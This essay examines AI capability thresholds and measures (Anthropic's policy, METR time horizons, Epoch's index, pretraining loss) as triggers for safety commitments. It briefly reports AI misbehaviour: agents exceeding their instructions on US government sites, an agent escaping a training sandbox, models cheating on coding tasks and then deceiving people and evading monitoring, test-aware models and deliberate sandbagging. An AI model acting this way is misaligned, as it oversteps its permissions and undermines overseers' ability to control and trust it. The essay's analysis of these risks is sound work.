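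Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research even more often. It added one in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, merged the two in February 2026, and revised the definition in April and again in July. Under version 3.4, Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models can replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

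Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as Anthropic would normally make in two. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, not by 18. The July revision also clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only offset a slowdown elsewhere and the overall rate stayed the same, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

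The company soon came close to this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

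Anthropic announced on November 10, in a filing for its planned stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold.

Using a forecast avoids the delay of waiting for measurements. In the same filing, Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

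Meeting the threshold did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic now plans to do the security research, logging and alignment assessments in its policy, and said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. Its stricter promises about competitors may not apply yet, because they take effect only when Anthropic has a model that crosses the threshold or is about to develop one. Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or when they would arrive.

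An if-then commitment depends on a company's stated intentions much more than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic defines the threshold, tests the models, interprets the results and decides the consequences. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can propose changes, which the board approves after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. One LessWrong commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

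An if-then commitment is as easy to revise as a mission statement, but it is harder to revise without anyone noticing. Anthropic's promise helped produce safeguards against biological weapons, and the company had to remove the pause publicly, in a new version with published reasons. OpenAI, by comparison, left its promise to assist a rival out of its new principles without saying whether the promise still applied.

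### How much research a threshold requires

Anthropic's current policy specifies many safeguards but no minimum amount of safety compute, staff or money. The officer responsible for the policy has to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", and the company decides what is sufficient. An early version specified one amount, 1 percent of compute for bringing out a model's abilities during tests. Anthropic replaced it in 2024 with a more general requirement to match the effort a real attacker would make. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its Roadmap, which they think would be relatively cheap.

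A promise to pause can indirectly affect how much a lab spends on safeguards, because it makes finishing them late expensive. Suppose Lab A will reach a threshold in six months, but its safeguards will take ten, and each month without a new model costs it $100 million. If it has promised to pause, the four-month delay will cost $400 million, so the lab could justify spending almost that much to finish the safeguards on time. Without the promise, it would face little more than embarrassment for being late, so it has much less reason to hire people or buy chips for the work.

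The same $400 million also gives Lab A a reason to argue that the model hasn't crossed the threshold. If the test is clear, Lab A can avoid the cost only by finishing the safeguards. If the results are as ambiguous as those for biological weapons, disputing them may be cheaper. Anthropic's removal of the pause reduced this temptation, but also the financial pressure to finish safeguards early.

This kind of pressure works best when a lab knows how to build what it needs. More engineers and chips can usually produce better classifiers. In 2023, Anthropic suggested that the fourth level might require looking inside a model to show that it won't behave catastrophically, and it's much less clear how much work that would take. Even with a firm promise to pause and an accurate test, managers would have to decide how many researchers and how much compute to devote to that problem years before they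 had a test result.

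## Measuring capability from outside: time horizons and combined indices

A safety commitment tied to a number produced outside the lab would be harder to bend than Anthropic's thresholds. METR and Epoch AI publish the best-known numbers of this kind. METR estimates each model's time horizon, and Epoch AI's capabilities index combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

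METR first measures how long tasks take people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. METR usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If three people finish a task in 2, 4 and 8 hours, its length is 4 hours, the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8.

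A model then attempts each task several times. Software and human reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating, and METR fits a curve to the remaining results. In the notation of Alexander Barry's analysis for METR (2026), slightly rearranged, the curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of task length, P follows an S-shaped logistic curve. When a task is as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and P is one half. METR picks the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

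Suppose a model succeeds in 80 percent of attempts at 2-hour tasks, 50 percent at 8-hour tasks and 20 percent at 32-hour tasks. A curve with h = 8 hours and β = 1 fits exactly. For the 2-hour tasks, t/h is 0.25, so P is 1/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. A second model with the same horizon but a β of 0.5 would succeed in 67 percent of attempts at 2-hour tasks and 33 percent at 32-hour tasks.

METR also publishes an 80 percent horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). It is 2 hours for the first model and 30 minutes for the second. Most employers would prefer the first model because it is more reliable. The second could be the bigger safety concern, since a hacker who can retry an attack many times needs only one success.

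An 8-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about eight hours. AI agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% success rate at its horizon is an average, and its chance of success varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR tested it on tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

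The people METR times are also new to each task, like freelancers on the first day of a contract. An employee who already knows the project would often be much quicker, so an 8-hour horizon corresponds to less than a day of that employee's work.

### Twenty-seven hours, give or take

On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

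METR has published several doubling times, which differ in the years they cover and the tasks they are based on. The first three rows below come from a January update by METR (2026).

| Period | Tasks | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original 170 tasks | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | Expanded set of 228 tasks | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | Expanded set of 228 tasks | 89 days |
| November 2026 estimate | Newer, harder tasks | About 110 days (3.6 months) |

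The choice of tasks affects the estimated doubling time. For the period since 2023, the original tasks gave 165 days and the expanded set gave 131, although the two estimates covered mostly the same models.

The difference between the top and bottom rows is large for a safety budget. If models' horizons doubled every 196 days, they would grow 3.6-fold during a twelve-month safety project. If they doubled every 3.6 months, they would grow tenfold, and the invented capability rule would require an extra 10 percentage points of safety share to allow for the delay.

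METR needed new tasks because the models it tested were failing few of the existing ones. Of the 228 tasks in the expanded set, only 31 would take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on 5 of those and estimated the length of the other 26. By May 2026 it was warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

Time-horizon estimates become very uncertain near the top of a task set. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Under the invented rule, a 12-hour horizon requires a safety share of about 16 percent, while the two ends of the interval require 12 and 23 percent. Few managers would accept a budget that could almost double depending on which tasks METR picked.

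Barry found that the fitting method can lower a model's estimated horizon when the model's results improve. When he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks had flattened the curve and stretched it toward longer tasks, and removing them made it steeper. When Barry left out the tasks that METR had made public, the estimate fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects the difference came from a handful of tasks that suited the model.

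The doubling time seems more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long each task takes people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is too long by the same factor, that factor cancels out when comparing one year with the next.

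This is encouraging for anyone who wants to base safety work on a capability trend. But METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

### Joining many tests into one index

A typical AI test is informative only for a short time. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent, so the test can't rank the models within either group. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by placing models and tests on a common scale. Its method underlies the *Epoch Capabilities Index*.

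They assume that each model has one number for its ability and each test has one for its difficulty. The expected score depends on the gap between the two:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and the slope a determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. With a slope of 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty scores 88 percent, and one 5 units above it scores over 99 percent, so further improvement barely changes the score.

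This lets Epoch compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and the easy test's difficulty is set at 0. Model X scores 50 percent on the easy test, so its ability is 0. Model Y scores 88 percent on it, so its ability is 2. Y also scores 27 percent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty is 3, which is 1 unit above Y's ability. Model Z takes only the hard test and scores 73 percent, so its ability is 4. Because Y took both tests, Epoch can place X and Z on the same scale, with Z 4 units ahead.

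Links can also spread errors. If Y's developer had trained it on the easy test's questions and it scored 95 percent, its ability would come out at 3. The hard test would then seem harder than it is, and Z would get a 5 even though its own scores hadn't changed. Epoch limits this danger by estimating all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, from the results of about 200 models on about 40 tests in the 2025 study.

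Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on average, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. In simulated data, they could also use the index to reliably detect a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. That would be soon enough for a lab to start moving chips to safety research, but not to finish a twelve-month project before models had changed a great deal.

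Epoch AI has since looked for a speed-up in real data, using four measures of capability, including its own index. It found a clear acceleration that seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The rate at which frontier models improved nearly doubled that year, according to an Epoch passage that Matheus Popst quotes in a comment on the AI Alignment Forum. Epoch warns that the finding may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, which suit reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers.

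The company Artificial Analysis has its own combined index, which averages each major model's results on a set of tests. The company runs the tests itself under common conditions, so it relies less on scores reported by others. It also reports what each model costs to run, which is useful for safety because a dangerous ability matters more when it is cheap to use. But an average can't connect old and new tests as Epoch's method does, so when the company replaces a test that has become too easy, scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

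### What the numbers leave out

A higher score usually means a better model, but it is much less certain that a gain of one unit, or one doubling, means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Moving from 50 to 60 percent on a software repair test might make a model slightly more convenient, or it might be enough for companies to leave the model unsupervised. Epoch's units come from an assumed curve, and METR's come from human working time, which may not match how hard a task is for a machine.

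*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked METR's time-horizon units using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, the relationship between task length and difficulty is fairly regular. The invented capability rule treats every doubling alike, so it would have made a lab add safety staff too quickly while its models were moving through that range. Today's frontier models are well past it.

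Almost all of these tests also use tasks that a computer can grade. METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

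Passing an automatic check is also easier than satisfying a human reviewer. METR studied software fixes written by AI agents that had passed a popular benchmark's tests, and found that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from Epoch's index with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the index-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because it converts one kind of score into another and the companies choose their own tasks. But METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier work, so some of the gap is surely real.

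A fixed gap would be manageable for a safety budget. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 15 percentage points under the invented rule, so whoever wrote the rule could start from a lower share. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would be harder to fix because benchmark trends would then overstate how fast models are becoming useful for real research. But a model can be good at hacking without being a good research colleague, because breaking into a system is a task with a checkable answer.

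Models also often suspect they are being tested, and METR's researchers have found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

### Which measure could carry a commitment?

Deciding how many chips a company gives up may require a better measure than a magazine article does. A measure used to set a safety commitment should meet at least five criteria. The lab should have little influence over the result. The measure should keep working as models improve, and it should treat different labs alike. Results should arrive soon enough to act on. A higher score should mean more danger, or at least more ability to do dangerous things.

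The ratings below are judgments, and people who know these measures well could reasonably move several of them up or down a step.

| | METR's time horizon | Epoch's index | Artificial Analysis's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from labs | Good | Fair | Good |
| Resistance to saturation | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Comparability between labs | Fair | Good | Good |
| Timeliness | Fair | Fair | Good |
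| Relevance to danger | Fair | Poor | Poor |

METR handles saturation poorly because its method is expensive. Timing three people on a 100-hour task means paying for 300 hours of skilled work, and some of those people may fail the task. Just weeks after announcing an expanded task set, METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that even this set was nearly saturated. Epoch can add a harder test to its index as soon as someone publishes one, and the old results remain on the same scale.

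METR gives every lab's models the same tasks, but it doesn't test every model. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR's public page has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. A lab whose budget depended on the time horizon of one of these models would have had to use an older model's score or wait. Epoch also has to wait for test results, but it can often combine existing ones.

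Epoch gets only a fair rating for independence because Google DeepMind researchers funded and took part in the work behind its index. There's no sign that this favored Google's models, and the method is public. But a regulator who planned to use the index would want Epoch to be more independent of the labs whose models it scores.

No measure in the table tracks danger well. METR's time horizon comes closest, since its tasks involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, which are the skills a model would need to automate AI research or attack a network. None of the tasks involve biological weapons, however. A combined index tracks danger less closely, because better results in mathematics competitions could raise a lab's score and therefore the amount of safety work required of it.

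Epoch's index therefore looks like the best guide to how fast models are improving overall. METR's horizon is a better guide to how much unsupervised work a model can do. To decide which safeguards a model requires, a lab would still need separate tests for particular dangers, such as Anthropic's tests for biological weapons.

### Models that outsiders can't test

All these trackers can test only the models they can access, which are mostly models that anyone can use, and labs have stronger ones internally. By November 2026 Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models, so a safety budget based on its public models could stay flat while its internal models kept improving.

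The size of the error depends on how far ahead the internal models are. If horizons double every 3.6 months and a lab's best internal model is six months ahead of its public one, the internal model's horizon is about 3.2 times as long. Under the invented rule, that adds 5 percentage points to the required safety share, and an outsider could not know they were missing.

Measurements from outside a lab can get the trend in capability wrong as well as the level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump, at Claude Mythos, with steady progress before and after it. The internal models don't fit that pattern, because they show that progress itself has sped up. Anthropic had earlier estimated a speed-up of about 1.7 times, and the newest internal models raised that estimate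 to about 1.9.

That second figure comes from METR's assessment of November 5, 2026, the most thorough study yet of capability inside a frontier lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

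METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. The comparison is between the rate of improvement since October 2025 and the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| What METR looked at | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
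| Other reasonable ways to analyze the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with METR's conclusion that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed. METR suggests two explanations. The index may understate how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later improvement look too steep and mean that the speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Or other developers may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does, which would leave Anthropic's figure roughly unchanged.

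METR also relied on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so readers can't fully judge how it got from this range to "about twice". Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of Anthropic's August report was less certain than the public one that the speed-up was below a factor of 2. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. Someone who read only the public report would have got a more reassuring picture than Anthropic's own staff had.

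### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

The cause of a speed-up matters for a safety budget because it affects how long the speed-up will last. If it comes from buying more chips, it will end when the money runs out. If it comes from AI that improves AI research, the pace could keep rising, since each better model would help build the next.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, but is very unsure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers had considered alarmist. Lifland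 and colleagues all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slow down.

Popst doubts that AI is the main cause. Popst estimates that Epoch's index began rising faster at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much. Labs may instead be getting a temporary boost from expensive new training methods that they have scaled up from almost nothing. METR partly agrees. It thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration of late 2025, and its 80 percent figure applies only to the current pace.

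If METR is right, AI must be helping individual researchers enormously. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that models improve partly because labs train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better methods. If each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, then to raise the total from 2 units to 4 without extra growth in compute, better methods have to contribute 3 units, three times as much as before.

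Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, and compute stays the same, tripling output takes nine times the labor, because the square root of 9 is 3. Cotra gives a range of 4 to 9 times, but thinks the figure may now be around 10 because the easiest discoveries have already been made. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put it at about 12.

Other assumptions lead to a much smaller number. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa guessed that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the overall speed of research and development. Estimates this far apart are a good reason not to base a safety budget on researchers' productivity.

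The most interesting reply to METR concerns the chips that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test will want more compute to test them. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but experiments use a separate supply. Tadepalli borrows a simple model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

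progress = labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labor and the lab doubles its research compute to match. Labor multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37, so together they double it. If this process accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR's estimate implies, AI accounts for 55 percent of that portion and compute for 45 percent. AI then accounts for 44 percent of the whole acceleration, compute for 36 percent, and other causes for the remaining 20 percent.

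This assumes Anthropic could get the extra compute at a steady price. But it must buy scarce chips or take them from training and paying customers, so each additional chip probably costs more than the last. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, says the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute to bring AI's share back to 80 percent. That seems steep, though perhaps not impossible during a chip shortage.

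Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a cause. Tadepalli says Anthropic added research compute because AI had made it more valuable. Anthropic would have had less reason to add it without AI, so METR could fairly credit AI with both its direct effect and the effect of the added compute. The distinction matters more to someone who wants to slow AI progress. In the example, a lab that kept the AI but couldn't increase its research compute would progress 1.46 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast. Tadepalli concludes that the argument favors rules restricting research compute.

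Outsiders can't yet check how much research compute Anthropic added. The company's total spending on compute is reportedly growing about fourfold a year, but that includes spending on the chips that serve its customers.

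## Pretraining loss as a measure shared between labs

A lab can measure its internal models long before outsiders can test them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its developers track its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post of November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs use this loss as a shared measure for deciding when to hold back. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss curve but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

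### How to calculate loss and perplexity

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came first, p₂ the probability it gave to the one that came second, and so on. Perplexity is e^loss. Suppose the text is "Paris is in France", with one token per word, and the model gives these probabilities:

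| Token that came next | Probability | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| is | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| in | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| France | 0.80 | 0.223 |

The last column adds up to 4.605, so the loss is 4.605/4, or 1.15. The perplexity is e^1.15, about 3.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among roughly three equally likely tokens. A model that was always certain and right would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

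Pachocki describes pretraining as building a compressor, because a program can use the model's predictions to store a token in about −log₂ p bits. The four tokens above would take 6.6 bits. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, so storing four of them without prediction would take about 66 bits. To compress text this well, a model has to learn a lot about grammar, facts and reasoning, and Pachocki thinks most of a modern model's intelligence comes from this process.

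### OpenAI's curve and the common limits

OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Reducing the loss from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1, which looks small for such a large change in what the models can do.

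Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between pretraining losses of about 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and suspects that nobody is testing for some of them yet. He also expects today's methods of auditing alignment to work less well and models to recognize more often that they are being tested. He therefore wants developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Labs would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

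This resembles an if-then commitment, except that labs would share the threshold and the required safeguard is a research result that nobody has yet. That makes the research result at least as important as the threshold. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that researchers are unlikely to find a way soon. If he's right, labs that reached the limit would have to wait a very long time or accept weak evidence, and they would be under enormous pressure to accept it.

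Pachocki left the first limit open, but there may not be much time to choose one. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the older rate, a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years. At the newer rate it would take less than five months, and a twelve-month safety project that began when models were at 0.76 would end with them at about 0.60.

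The newer rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Brockman described a model from about March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have applied that research in a few successively larger training runs. If so, the steep part of the curve is mostly OpenAI catching up, and the curve will flatten once it has. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is definitely right. It is a good reason not to extrapolate the newer rate for several years.

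Part of the curve's shape could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, raised this worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the curve corrects for this.

### The November 30 essay and the September pause

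Eight days after Pachocki's post, Altman and Brockman argued more broadly for limits in their essay on keeping people in control. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. They want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they can't understand it. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

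Their argument requires a measure of AI relative to people, which loss doesn't provide. A loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code measures how well a model predicts that code. To draw a conclusion about superintelligence from it, someone would have to know which abilities appear at which loss. According to Mowshowitz, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by pointing out that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

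The essay also mentions OpenAI's September pause, which the company announced hours after disclosing, on September 25, that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of them. One group of agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. Another found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to.

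According to Constantin, OpenAI says the cause was a different incident, in which an agent escaped from a training sandbox. Both incidents could have contributed.

In either case, OpenAI stopped because of what its agents had done. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to pause again. OpenAI alone decided when to stop and what would be enough to start again, and it published no number for either. Pachocki's limits would improve on this because everyone would know in advance when labs had to stop. But labs would still need pauses like the one in September, because an agent can break out of a sandbox whatever its model's pretraining loss.

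### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan's main objection is that loss depends only on pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. A lab can make a model far more capable in this stage without changing its pretraining loss.

To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared the loss of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

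| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The loss barely changed from GPT-4o to o3, while the index rose by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable by 12 points.

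The table also has some evidence in favor of loss, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Lower loss does seem to help when later training is similar, which is why Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But labs no longer keep later training similar, so models with the same loss can end up very different.

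The problem also appears over time, not just between pairs of models. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Suppose a lab had promised to raise its safety share by 3 percentage points each time its loss fell by 0.05. It would have added about half a percentage point between GPT-4 and o3, then 8.5 points between o3 and the model at 0.76. Safety investment would have barely grown while reasoning models transformed what AI could do, and the lab would then have had to hire very quickly.

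Regulators made a similar assumption earlier. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that laws in several countries were based on the expectation that stronger AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning methods. California's SB 53 at least counts the operations used in later rounds of training.

Loss might still be useful for setting an upper limit on a model's ability, if a given amount of pretraining allowed only so much ability no matter how well a lab did everything else. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* provides some support for this idea, though it studies compute budgets, not loss. Across thousands of public models, it found that two teams with the same budget can end up with very different capabilities, but that the best performance reliably achievable at each budget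 stays stable over time for most tasks. Mathematical reasoning was the exception, which is a problem for a safety rule because AI research also depends on mathematics and on answers that a computer can check.

### Making the number worse on purpose

Companies usually want good scores, but a lab near a loss limit would want a higher loss. Kaplan warns that training choices and test formatting can shift a model's loss. Stein-Perlman thinks a lab could easily raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities it cares about.

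One crude way to raise a model's loss without changing how it ranks tokens is to multiply all its probabilities by 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over its 100,000 tokens. A loss of 0.76 would rise by about −ln 0.9, or 0.105, to roughly 0.87. On OpenAI's curve, that would make one of the company's strongest models look almost as weak as GPT-4.5.

Anyone who could examine the model would quickly catch this trick. A lab could try something subtler, such as leaving text that resembles the test out of pretraining and teaching the model the same skills later. Davidmanheim agrees that a lab could easily sabotage its score on a particular dataset, but thinks most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. That may be true of measures that depend on the model's effort, since a model that suspects it is being tested can answer badly on purpose.

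A loss limit could also lead honest labs to use more reinforcement learning, which can make their models stronger even if they can't lower their loss. Kaplan worries that this would be more dangerous. A model rewarded for high scores may learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes an Anthropic study from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat at programming tasks went on to deceive people and avoid monitoring. Nobody has tried a loss limit, so the size of the shift is a guess, but labs would have a clear incentive to make it and already know how.

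Lorica notes that labs could also use the wait to develop better training methods. A lab held at a loss of 0.70 for a year might learn enough to train a model at 0.62 as soon as the limit was relaxed. Stein-Perlman would rather limit the compute that labs use for research, because that would also slow the discovery of new methods.

### Whether two labs' numbers can be compared

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the curve runs from the first Claude to Anthropic's latest internal models. Comparing it with OpenAI's curve doesn't show which lab is ahead, because each lab calculated its losses on its own private data and in its own units.

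The units matter because labs split text into tokens differently. Suppose a second model also gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.01 but splits it into six tokens instead of four. Its loss per token is 4.605/6, or 0.77, compared with 1.15 for the first model, even though both predict the phrase equally well. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look much closer to the limit than they were. Defenders of the proposal replied that it wasn't yet a specific rule and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment is easy, since dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens gives both models the same score.

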